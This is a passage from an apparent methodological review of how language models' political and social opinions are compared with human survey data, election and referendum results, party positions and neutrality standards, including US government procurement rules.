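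Demographic characteristics also overlap. Eastern Orthodox respondents had low scores, and so did Bulgaria, where most people are Orthodox. The overall figures can't show whether religion or country is responsible. Comparing Orthodox Bulgarians with other Bulgarians would help separate the two. Wightman and colleagues chart each group against its country's average, leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people.

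### Links between answers

Suppose half of a group favours higher taxes, the other half favours stricter border controls, and nobody favours both. A model that simulates the group could favour each policy half the time, independently of the other. Both averages would match the group's, but a quarter of the simulated people would favour both policies and a quarter would favour neither.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* proposes checking the correlations between answers as well as the averages. The paper compares two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, imitate ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. One was persona prompting, in which the researchers told the model to answer as a member of the group. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 trained further on Reddit forums, such as r/AskAGerman, where members of each group answer questions. The human baseline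 was the World Values Survey. Each version of the model answered each of 193 questions 500 times.

OpinionGPT came closer than persona prompting to the distribution of human answers on individual questions for eight of the ten groups. The researchers also calculated each group's average answer to the 175 questions with ordered options, and measured how the averages for each pair of questions correlated across the ten groups. For example, groups that attach more importance to family might also attach more importance to respect for authority. This gave 15,225 correlations for the human data and the same number for each imitation method. The researchers compared the human correlations with the simulated ones, then repeated the analysis with the questions combined into 12 topics.

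In the table, "pattern" is the correlation between the human and simulated correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. "Error" is the root mean square difference between them, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column compares two random halves of the human respondents.

| Measure | OpinionGPT | Persona prompting | Two halves of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, pattern | 0.090 | 0.158 | 0.999 |
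| Questions, error | 0.638 | 0.679 | 0.006 |
| Topics, pattern | −0.018 | 0.240 | 0.997 |
| Topics, error | 0.718 | 0.676 | 0.011 |

Persona prompting reproduced the pattern better, although OpinionGPT had matched the answers to individual questions better and also had the smaller error for pairs of questions. Both methods did poorly. When the researchers randomly shuffled the human averages to destroy any links between questions, the error was 0.849, not much worse than either method's.

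The exact figures deserve caution. An earlier version of *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, from January 2026, gave much higher values for the pattern. On questions, the values were 0.594 for OpinionGPT and 0.625 for persona prompting, and on topics they were 0.449 and 0.362. OpinionGPT was ahead on topics in that version but is behind in the published one. The published confidence intervals are narrow, but they cover only the randomness in the model's answers, not how the results would change with a different set of ten groups.

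The human groups are also imperfect matches for the personas. The persona prompt for "old people" described someone over 45, but the human baseline included everyone born in or before 1980, some of whom were in their late thirties when surveyed. The ten groups overlap, because the same woman can count as German, female and conservative.

These correlations are between group averages, so they don't show how individuals' opinions correlate within a group. Conservatives might average higher than liberals on two questions, even though the conservatives who score highest on the first question score lowest on the second. A model could reproduce the difference between the groups without reproducing this relationship among conservatives.

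The study could not test this because the model answered every question separately, so no set of answers belonged to the same simulated person. The researchers suggest having the model complete a whole questionnaire with its earlier answers in view. An auditor could then compare the correlations between answers among simulated conservatives with those among real ones. This comparison matters most when a model stands in for a population, as in a simulated poll.

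## Tests against chance and human disagreement

An alignment score of 0.85 means little on its own. On any yes-or-no question where between 35% and 65% of people say yes, answering at random would score at least as well. Two small samples from the same population could easily score lower when compared with each other.

Every comparison with people therefore needs both the uniform baseline and the distance between human samples or groups as controls. That distance shows how much people differ from one another, whether through sampling noise or real disagreement.

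### Answer order in a census experiment

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) compared 43 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-4, with the US population. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey and the answers of about 3.2 million people. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter.

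The questions ask for facts, such as a person's sex and whether "this person" has given birth in the past year. A model has no sex, so no answer is correct for it, but its probabilities could still match the population's answers. Americans' answers divide almost evenly on sex, while most people answer no to the question about giving birth, so a model that reproduced the population would have higher entropy on the first question than on the second. Instead, each model's answers had similar entropy on both.

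Much of the difference between models came from the answer labels. Every model substantially favoured or avoided the letter A, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to choose the same letter whatever the question. People often favour the first option in a list, but the models' bias remained when the researchers moved the letter A to other positions. Swapping the answers "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 seem to represent a mostly male or a mostly female population.

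To remove these effects, the researchers put the answers in every possible order and averaged the results. They used up to 5,000 orders for questions with more than six answers, and up to 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. Suppose a model answering a yes-or-no question gives the letter A a probability of 80%, whichever answer is labelled A. It says yes 80% of the time when "yes" comes first and 20% when "no" comes first, so its average is 50%. The model is quite predictable on each prompt, but the content of the answers has no effect on its choice. A uniform average after shuffling therefore doesn't mean that a model picks at random each time.

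After shuffling, the base models' answers were almost uniform on every question. The post-trained models' answers varied more, but post-training clearly moved answers closer to the census only in the largest models. On average, every model's answers were closer to the uniform baseline than to the answers of the United States as a whole or of any of the 50 states. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its answers were closer to the census than to the uniform baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions.

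### Why divided groups look well matched

If a model's answers are close to uniform, it will match divided groups best, whatever those groups believe. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, putting the model first. For a model that splits 50/50 and a group in which a share p favours a policy, the divergence is

KL(model‖group) = ½ log(½ / p) + ½ log(½ / (1 − p))

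With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

| Group in favour | Group against | Divergence | Model's signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0.005 nats | −5 points |
| 45% | 55% | 0.005 nats | +5 points |
| 90% | 10% | 0.51 nats | −40 points |
| 10% | 90% | 0.51 nats | +40 points |

Swapping the majority and minority in a group changes the sign of the gap but not the divergence, so the model appears equally close to the first two groups even though they are on opposite sides of the issue.

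Putting the group first gives a simple rule for any number of options, k:

KL(group‖uniform) = log k − H(group)

H is the entropy of the group's answers, which measures how divided the group is. When the model's answers are spread evenly across the options, its divergence from the group depends only on H.

A model with a mild opinion of its own can produce the same confusion. If 60% of its answers favour the policy, it is 15 points from the group that narrowly opposes it (45% in favour) and 30 points from the group with 90% in favour. An alignment score would put the model closer to the opponents than to the strongest supporters.

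This could also explain why Santurkar and colleagues found base models closest to groups such as people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. In the same Pew polls, these groups had the most evenly spread answers among the income, political and religious groups. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, had the least evenly spread answers among the age and marital groups. So the base models might have produced much the same ranking without having learned anything about these groups' opinions.

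Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people after post-training could also be an artifact. On the Pew polls, three large post-trained Llama models followed the entropy pattern only after the researchers shuffled the answer options. This makes the explanation plausible for OpenAI's older post-trained models, but confirming it would require shuffling the options for those models too.

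A link between entropy and closeness also doesn't prove that a model has no opinions. A more direct check is to give the uniform baseline the same test as the model. For the model that favours the policy in 60% of its answers, the results are:

| Group in favour | Model's alignment score | Uniform baseline's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |

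The model scores higher with the divided group, but it does better than chance only with the group that is 90% in favour. Using the difference from chance instead of the raw score therefore reverses which group the model appears to represent better.

### Later models and the uniform baseline

The census result covers models up to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The nearest thing to a retest is by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), who tested 45 models in *SimBench*, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, on subjects from political opinions to moral dilemmas, and scored each model against the uniform baseline:

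score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people ÷ uniform baseline's distance from people)

A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does no better than the uniform baseline scores 0. The score uses total variation distance. The formula would divide by zero when people are evenly split, so the researchers replaced the denominator with its average over the dataset.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8. Most of the models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Even the best models often did worse than the uniform baseline on datasets about conspiracy beliefs, manipulative attitudes and humour.

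The score does not establish Hu and colleagues' claim that the best model's predictions are still closer to a uniform distribution than to people. It only compares the prediction's distance from people with the uniform baseline's distance from people. Suppose 70% of people choose one of two options, so the uniform baseline of 50% is 20 points off. Predictions of 58% and 82% are both 12 points off, so both score 40. Both are closer to people than the baseline is, but only the 82% prediction is closer to people than to the baseline.

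Unlike the census experiment, *SimBench* asked its post-trained models to state what percentage of a described population would choose each option. Hu and colleagues found that these stated percentages matched people much better than the probabilities of the answer letters did. The near-uniform census answers may therefore partly reflect how the answers were elicited, since a model can have learned a good deal about a population without this showing in its choice of letters.

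The confound can also run in the opposite direction. Post-training often concentrates a model's answers on one option. A model that always gives the majority's answer is 10 points from a group split 90/10 but 45 points from one split 55/45, so it matches the more united group better. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found a related pattern across questions, where GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers were further from people's on the questions that divided people most.

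Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and found the same trade-off. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit disappeared when the normalised entropy of people's answers reached about 0.8 (1 is a uniform distribution), which is a split of about 76 to 24 on a question with two options. Post-training made the predictions worse on more divided questions.

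Some group differences remain in scores that use the uniform baseline. When Hu and colleagues asked five leading models to predict the answers of people with a particular level of religious practice, instead of those of the general population, the score fell by 9.9 points on average, compared with only 1.2 points for men or women. The researchers had chosen questions on which groups differed strongly, so the drops would probably be smaller in a typical survey. Entropy may still contribute to them, because the formula does not use a separate uniform baseline for each group.

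### Repeating a question and reordering its answers

The 2026 models' answers in the European Social Survey study look far from random. DeepSeek V4, the least consistent of the ten models, gave its most common answer about 15 times out of 20 on average. GPT-5.5 did so about 18 times and Claude Opus 4.6 about 19 times. If a model chose at random among five options, its most common answer would usually appear only six or seven times out of 20.

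These figures do not contradict the census result, because Wightman and colleagues repeated each prompt without changing it. A model that always picks the first option would give the same answer to 20 identical prompts, but its answers would be spread evenly across the options after averaging over every answer order. The paper's table uses "uniform" to describe identical answers, which is easy to misread because identical answers are as far from a uniform distribution as possible.

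The models in that study answered with numbers on a labelled scale, so they could not favour the letter A, but they could still favour a particular number or one end of the scale. The researchers would need to reverse the scale to detect this.

Models also vary in how consistently they answer, enough to affect their scores. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' answers, DeepSeek V4's most common answer changed at least once on 23 of 45 questions, compared with four for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval for DeepSeek V4's overall alignment score ran from 0.594 to 0.650. Resampling only the survey respondents gave an interval from 0.608 to 0.609, so almost all the uncertainty came from the model's answers, including changes in which questions had a valid answer. The differences between groups of people were much more stable.

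In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 questions from international surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a setting meant to make each model's answers repeatable. They reversed the order of the answer options and, separately, changed whether the model had to reply with a number or with the option's full text. Both changes shifted every model's answers, often by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of the differences between countries was 0.114, so a trivial change to the format could move a model's answers further than a change of country typically moves human answers.

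Other experiments had the models judge cover letters that expressed different cultural values. When the models had to give an explanation before the rating, their average preference between long-term and short-term orientation shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their preferences about hierarchy barely changed. A single stability check on one value may therefore be weak evidence of how stable the others are.

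Leaving out a neutral option can also create an apparent skew. Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o forced choices between two outcomes and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, some countries scored higher than others. Forced choices can turn a tiny difference into a ranking, but a neutral option can hide a real preference, so the five-point result does not prove that the model has none.

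### How far apart people are

Two random halves of the same sample differ only through sampling noise. On a yes-or-no question, the average difference between them is about

0.8 × √[2p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the share who say yes and n is the number of people in each half. If opinion is evenly divided, halves of 500 people differ by about 2.5 points and halves of 30 by about 10. A model that is 10 points from a sample of 30 people may therefore be no further away than another 30 people from the same group.

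*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applies this control to rankings of survey questions. The researchers split their respondents into random halves 1,000 times and measured how well the two halves' rankings agreed. For average answers, the correlation between halves was 0.98. The ranking from a model without extra training correlated at only 0.71 with that from a half-sample, so sampling noise explains very little of the model's error.

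For differences by ideology, the halves correlated at only 0.35, while a model trained further on 2024 data reached 0.47. The model can do better than the other half of the respondents because that half has its own sampling noise and the model's prediction does not. If the correlation between halves is r, the highest expected correlation between a noise-free prediction and one half is about √r, which is 0.59 here. The model was still below that maximum.

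Auditors also need human samples of the right size. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared each test sample with an equally large sample of other people. On one measure with an ideal value of 1, the human samples scored 1.06 or 1.07. A simulated population that scored 1.07 would therefore be no worse than real people on that measure.

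Sample size also explains why human consistency can look different from study to study. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) resampled people from the World Values Survey and found correlations between the samples of 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. Models were less consistent when the researchers varied the prompt, but the human figures measure the effect of sampling different people, not of changing the prompt. A fair comparison would also vary the questions given to people.

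Distances between countries reflect real disagreement as well as noise, so they help show whether the gap between a model and people is large. Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. With one prompt, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between countries. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94. With either prompt, people in another country were on average a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to answer as someone from there.

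These ratios also need a uniform baseline. Random choices among four options would be about 0.4 away from a country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1. If two countries' averages typically differ by 0.11 to 0.16, random choices would be 2.5 to 3.5 times as far away. By this rough estimate, the optimised prompt did better than chance and the other prompt did much worse. It is hard to do that much worse than random answers, so the 6.14 figure deserves checking before anyone relies on it.

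### Correlations within a questionnaire

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested whether models' answers to different questions are related to each other as people's answers are. Four small open models answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. In each conversation, a model answered the whole questionnaire with its earlier answers still in context, and the conversation counted as one respondent.

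Libovický then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, first across people and then across a model's conversations. The self-correlation distance compares the two sets of correlations:

distance = √Σ(hᵢⱼ − mᵢⱼ)²

Here hᵢⱼ is the correlation between questions i and j among people, and mᵢⱼ is the same correlation in the model's answers. The published values are too small to be raw sums over so many pairs, so they must have been rescaled and are useful mainly for comparison with one another.

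The table compares the models' English answers with those of Americans. The models explained their reasoning before each answer, and Libovický sampled their responses instead of always taking the most probable next word. The mean squared difference compares answers to individual questions. For both measures, a lower value means a closer match.

| Comparison | Mean squared difference | Self-correlation distance |
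|---|---|---|
| Pairs of countries | 0.009 to 0.069 | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B and Americans | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 8B and Americans | 0.059 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Americans | 0.062 | 1.25 |
| EuroLLM 9B and Americans | 0.125 | 1.74 |

The six countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Czechia, Iran and China. On individual questions, Mistral was about as close to Americans as Western countries were to one another. But its self-correlation distance was far greater than that between any two of the six countries, including the United States and Iran.

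The strength of the correlations helps explain this. Libovický measured their overall size at about 1.66 for people and 2.80 for Mistral, so you could predict Mistral's other answers from one of its answers better than you could for a person. Llama 3's correlations were close to the human ones in overall size, at 1.70, so its distance from people must come mostly from linking different pairs of questions than people do, or linking them in the opposite direction.

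A chance baseline is a respondent whose answers are all unrelated, so that the correlations between them are zero. Its distance from people would be at most the overall size of the human correlations, about 1.66, assuming the paper scales both figures the same way. EuroLLM was further from people than that, and Mistral was barely closer. The correlations between these two models' answers therefore matched the human ones little or no better than zeros would.

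With 100 conversations, the standard error of a weak correlation is about 0.1, compared with about 0.03 for a survey of 1,200 people, so some of the gap between the models and the countries could be noise. Comparing the models with samples of 100 people would show how much of the gap is due to sample size.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) recommends another test for measures that search for the best match between two patterns, because such a search can produce a high similarity even from unrelated data. The test involves shuffling the data about 500 times and checking how often the shuffled version matches as well as the real one. Together with a human comparison, this would distinguish a model that has learned some of the links between people's opinions from one that merely has strong correlations.

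Sampling also greatly affects the simpler measure. When Mistral explained its reasoning but always took the most probable next word, its mean squared difference from Americans rose from 0.022 to 0.188, nearly three times the largest difference between any two of the countries. Libovický recommends at least 100 sampled responses, whereas most of the earlier studies he reviewed used between one and ten.

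The four models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their exact distances may not apply to current assistants. But overly strong correlations also appear in more recent work. In one test from *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, a Qwen model's simulated opinions on taxes and veterans' care correlated 1.53 times as strongly with opinions on other topics as real people's did.

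## Comparison with parties, votes and standards of neutrality

Many claims that a language model is politically biased are based on comparing the model with the official positions of parties, the result of an election or referendum, a court ruling, the zero point of a questionnaire, or a rule that opposing sides deserve equal treatment. These baselines are cheap to obtain and require no survey, and votes are real decisions, but none of these baselines is the average opinion of a population.

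### Why zero is not the average voter

A political test usually gives points for left-wing and right-wing answers, and zero is where they cancel out. How voters score depends on which statements the test's author chose. Take ten statements, on each of which 70% of voters give the left-wing answer, and count each left-wing answer as −1 and each right-wing answer as +1. The average voter scores

10 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −4

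A model that gives six left-wing answers and four right-wing ones scores −2, which is to the left of zero but to the right of the average voter. If the author switched to left-wing proposals that only 30% of voters support, the average voter would score +4, even though voters' opinions had not changed.

A German study shows what a zero point can stand for in practice. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave seven open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting advice application. The models answered yes, neutral or no, in German and in English, and the researchers calculated how closely the answers agreed with each party's. They then imagined a parliament in which each of the five main parties in the Bundestag held seats in line with its agreement score, and calculated its average position:

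θ = Σ pᵢnᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Here nᵢ is a party's number of seats and pᵢ is its place in the chamber: −1 for Die Linke, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. Zero is therefore the position of a party that the researchers themselves describe as centre-left. If a sixth party won seats, zero would fall between the third and fourth parties instead.

All seven models were left of zero, and the larger ones were further left. The average was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for those with 70 billion.

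The real Bundestag is to the right of zero on this scale. Exler and colleagues put it at 37%, but with the seats from the 2025 election their formula gives about 21%, so only the direction is reliable. If scores were measured from the elected parliament instead of from the Greens, every model would be further left than its published score.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because a voter picks one party while the formula spreads a model's seats over all five. A model that gave exactly Die Linke's answers would agree 100% with Die Linke, 75% with the SPD, 80% with the Greens, 30% with the CDU/CSU and 20% with the AfD. It would score only 34% to the left, whereas a parliament made up only of Die Linke members would score 100%. A better baseline would be the scores of ordinary voters who had answered the same 38 statements.

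The effect of size also has more than one explanation. A model that always answers "neutral" agrees about equally with every party, so it scores close to zero, and so does a model that answers at random. Mistral 7B gave neutral answers to all but three of the English statements, and its agreement scores put it only about 2% to the left. Neutral answers can't explain the gap between the two versions of Llama 3, since neither gave any in English. The small version was about 13% to the left and the large one about 25%, but the small one may have answered less consistently. Rewording the statements would help test this. Barmettler also cites a 2026 comparison by Peng and colleagues in which size did not predict a model's position.

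### Swiss questions and Swiss referenda

Switzerland holds national referenda several times a year, so researchers can compare models with voters as well as parties. Barmettler first gave 66 models the 75 questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice website, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament. The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing SVP.

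He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. Each model saw the official booklet in four languages and at three levels of detail. The main results use the short German summary and cover eight models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote 98% of the time.

On the referenda, most models' answers were closest to the positions of two parties nearer the centre, Die Mitte and the FDP. Claude was an exception, and its answers were closest to the Green Liberals' positions in both tests. On average, the eight models' answers agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referenda.

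Barmettler also correlated each party's left-right position with each model's agreement with that party. The average correlation went from −0.77 on the questionnaire to +0.34 on the referenda. This change is statistically significant across the eight models, but none of the referendum correlations is significant on its own, which is unsurprising with only six parties.

The table shows how often each model voted the same way as the Swiss public. A close vote is one in which the winning side got at most 55%.

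| Model | Voted yes | Agreed with the result | Agreed on close votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 97.9% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 95.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 85.1% | 69.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 79.2% | 53.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 72.9% | 61.5% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 70.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 69.6% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 60.4% | 53.8% |

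### A model that always votes no

Grok's 60.4% sounds like moderate agreement with the public, but a model that rejected everything would have done nearly as well. GPT-5.4 voted yes 23 times and matched 47 of the 48 results, so voters must have accepted either 22 or 24 proposals. Grok voted yes three times and matched 29 results. If voters had accepted 24 proposals and rejected 24, Grok could have matched at most 27. So they accepted 22 and rejected 26, and a model that always votes no would score

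26 / 48 = 54.2%

Grok beat that by three votes. All three of its yes votes went to proposals that passed, and the same arithmetic shows that all eight of Mistral's did too. Both models seem to have had some ability to pick proposals that voters would accept, but they voted no far too often. Their yes rates were 40 and 29 points below the public's 46%, a gap the agreement score does not show.

A tendency to vote no can also look like a political lean. Barmettler counts 23 proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 17 where it was the conservative one. If a left-wing party and a right-wing party took opposite sides on all 40, a model that always voted no would agree with the left 42.5% of the time and with the right 57.5% of the time. It would appear to lean right even though its votes did not depend on what was proposed. Grok came close to this, rejecting 91% of the progressive proposals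 and 94% of the conservative ones.

Barmettler suggests that models become more cautious when given concrete proposals, which would move them away from left-wing parties that want change. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral but not GPT-5.4, Claude or Command A, which voted yes about half the time.

### Remembering the results

Another possibility is that the models had read about the referenda. GPT-5.4 and Claude each matched 12 of the 13 close votes, and random guessing would match at least 12 only about once in 600 attempts. Without some memory of the results, a model's politics would have to track the Swiss public's very closely to match that many.

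Barmettler checked whether agreement fell on referenda held after a model's release, which the model could not have memorised. Agreement fell from 80% to 75% for Command A and from 75% to 62.5% for Llama. Neither fall was statistically significant, but each of the later figures is based on only eight votes, and six matches out of eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The check also provides little evidence about GPT-5.4, whose score most needs explaining.

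He argues that memory could not have produced the shift towards the centre, because remembering a result does not determine which party a model agrees with. But it does when the model matches nearly every result. GPT-5.4 matched all but one, so the number of votes on which it agrees with a party can differ by only one from the number of times that party was on the winning side. Its apparent centrism may largely reflect which parties win Swiss referenda.

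Even without memorisation, agreeing with a result is different from resembling the voters. In the closest referendum, a model that voted with the winners agreed with 50.4% of voters and one that voted with the losers agreed with 49.6%, yet the first gets full marks and the second gets none. The result also leaves out everyone who didn't vote.

### Separating the baseline from the questions

The Swiss study compares models with the same six parties in both halves, so the models' shift from the left to the centre did not come from choosing different parties as the baseline. The halves differed in their questions, in the number of answer options (four on the questionnaire, two on the ballot) and in how they measured a party's position. The first half used the answers of the party's members, and the second used the party's official recommendation. The questionnaire prompts also included arguments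 for and against, while the short referendum summaries did not.

Barmettler argues that fewer answer options could lower overall agreement but not reverse its direction, although he accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in behaviour. Someone could test part of this with the existing data by converting the questionnaire answers to yes or no, comparing them with the majority view in each party, and checking whether the left-wing parties still come first.

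Holding a model's answers fixed isolates the effect of the baseline. DeepSeek's votes agreed with the Swiss government's recommendations 89.1% of the time and with Die Mitte's 88.4% of the time, but with the referendum results only 69.6% of the time. From the same votes, an auditor could conclude that DeepSeek matches the government closely or that it matches the public rather poorly.

The choice of average matters on the questionnaire too. The SVP has 58 of the 184 members in the comparison, so the average member is further right than the average party. If we number the parties from 1 on the left to 6 on the right, the average party is at 3.5 and the average member at 3.8. A model at 3.6 would be to the right of the average party but to the left of the average member.

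The choice of distance measure can also change which party is nearest. Barmettler placed the models on a two-dimensional map of the members' answers. The models' average position was closest to the Green Liberals and Die Mitte, even though their agreement scores were generally highest with the Social Democrats and the Greens. The map captures about two thirds of the variation between members, while the agreement score uses every question.

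### Asking people or models to judge slant

Some tests show people a model's answers and ask which way they lean, instead of comparing the answers with a set of opinions. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did this in 2025, and Barmettler cites their work as showing that users see models as left-leaning. He suggests that this impression may not match how models vote on concrete proposals. The impression and the votes could differ and both be right, because users judge the wording and emphasis of a written answer, which a yes or no vote doesn't have.

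A panel of users is also less free of a baseline than it seems. If each person measures slant from their own position r, and the model is at m, then

average perceived slant = m − average r

When a panel rates a model's answers, the panel's average political position becomes the baseline. The same answers would look further left to a panel of only conservatives. Raters may correct for their own views to some extent, but an audit that uses a panel should still report who the raters were.

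Another approach is to define neutrality in writing and have models apply the definition. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) did this in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, using articles on 1,394 politicians covered by both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The definition was based on Wikipedia's own policy and included an impartial tone and a clear distinction between facts and opinions.

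The four judges used very different thresholds. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles as neutral, and Claude only 25%. Across all judges, 39% of the ratings for Grokipedia and 29.7% of those for Wikipedia indicated bias, but these percentages would change with a different panel. The comparison between the encyclopedias is more reliable, because each judge applied its own threshold to both. All four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, although Grok found the smallest difference.

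Vlahos and colleagues repeated the ratings for 100 of the pairs without the definition, and 86% of the ratings stayed the same. They see this as evidence that the definition did not unfairly favour Wikipedia. It also suggests that the judges relied mostly on their own idea of neutrality rather than on the definition.

The definition also reintroduces opinions, because it requires an article to present significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally". Someone has to decide the proportions, and the article could differ depending on whether they reflect support among the public, experts or published sources.

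### Equal treatment of opposing requests

A paired-prompt test avoids the question of proportions. The tester asks a model for the same kind of help on opposite sides of an issue, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and an essay against them, and compares the two replies:

gap = quality of help for the left − quality of help for the right

In a test with paired prompts, the baseline is the model's own reply to the opposite request. The two replies could differ in that one side gets a refusal, a shorter essay, weaker arguments or extra warnings. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, a month after OpenAI published its own evaluation of political bias.

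This method is suited to testing whether a model serves users on both sides equally well, but it can't show what the model says when nobody has asked it to take a side. A model could write equally good essays for and against gun laws and still give the left-wing answer to every item on a questionnaire. The result also depends on someone's judgement of which requests are opposites and which replies are equally good.

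Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If nearly all the evidence supports one side of a factual dispute, a model that wrote equally confident answers for both sides would get a perfect score for equal treatment but mislead half of its users. A test has to distinguish disputes about values from disputes about facts, though political issues often involve both.

### Neutrality in US government contracts

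The US government has made neutrality a condition for buying language models. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the order instructs developers not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The order departs from equal treatment by naming a dogma associated with only one side.

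Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told federal agencies how to apply the order. This memo from the White House budget office leaves out the order's reference to DEI. It requires new contracts for language models to address both principles. National security systems are exempt, though the memo encourages agencies to apply it to them too. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

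Under the memo, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The standard is based on intent and disclosure, with no specified population, scale or maximum gap. A model that picked up a strong lean from its training corpus could therefore arguably meet it, while a model with a slight lean that its developer deliberately added and hid would fail.

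Agencies may also ask a vendor for the results of its own bias tests, and Vought gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example. So equal treatment is the closest thing to a baseline in the memo. But it is optional, and a vendor could submit a test that uses a different baseline.

The rules have since diverged. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, issued three versions of a contract clause in 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March draft named DEI as a prohibited dogma and the June draft dropped that reference. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final version, issued on September 28, replaced the two principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity.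 The clause took effect on October 19, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow.

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs. The natural baseline for that duty is the model before the change, so a contractor whose model was heavily biased from the start would have nothing to report as long as the bias stayed the same.

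The Pentagon kept both principles. Its October 20 guidance requires compliance with the order and the memo but lets officials adapt the contract wording to each purchase. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the rules. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported in November that the wording is broad enough for officials to apply it unevenly. One official could accept a model because it treats both sides alike in a paired-prompt test, while another rejects it because it scores left of zero on a questionnaire.

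## Studies that judge one model against several baselines

The most direct evidence on baseline choice comes from studies that collect a model's answers once and compare them with several baselines. If the result changes, the model's behaviour can't be the reason. When two officials apply different tests to a model and reach opposite verdicts, both the questions and the baseline differ, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

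For a signed gap, the effect of a swap is simple arithmetic:

(m − b₁) − (m − b₂) = b₂ − b₁

A new baseline moves every model's gap by the same amount, because the model's position m cancels out when we calculate the change. With alignment scores and correlations, however, a new baseline can raise one model's result and lower another's.

### Sign, ranking and verdict

A sign reversal turns a positive gap into a negative one, which happens when the model lies between the two baselines. A ranking reversal changes which of two models is closer to the baseline. A verdict reversal changes a label such as "aligned" or "biased", which usually depends on a threshold or a significance test.

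Suppose model A answers yes to a question 50% of the time and model B 66% of the time. An auditor calls a model aligned if its yes rate is within 10 percentage points of the baseline.

| Share of the baseline that says yes | Model A's gap | Model B's gap | Closer model | Is A aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | +5 points | +21 points | A | Yes |
| 57% | −7 points | +9 points | A | Yes |
| 62% | −12 points | +4 points | B | No |

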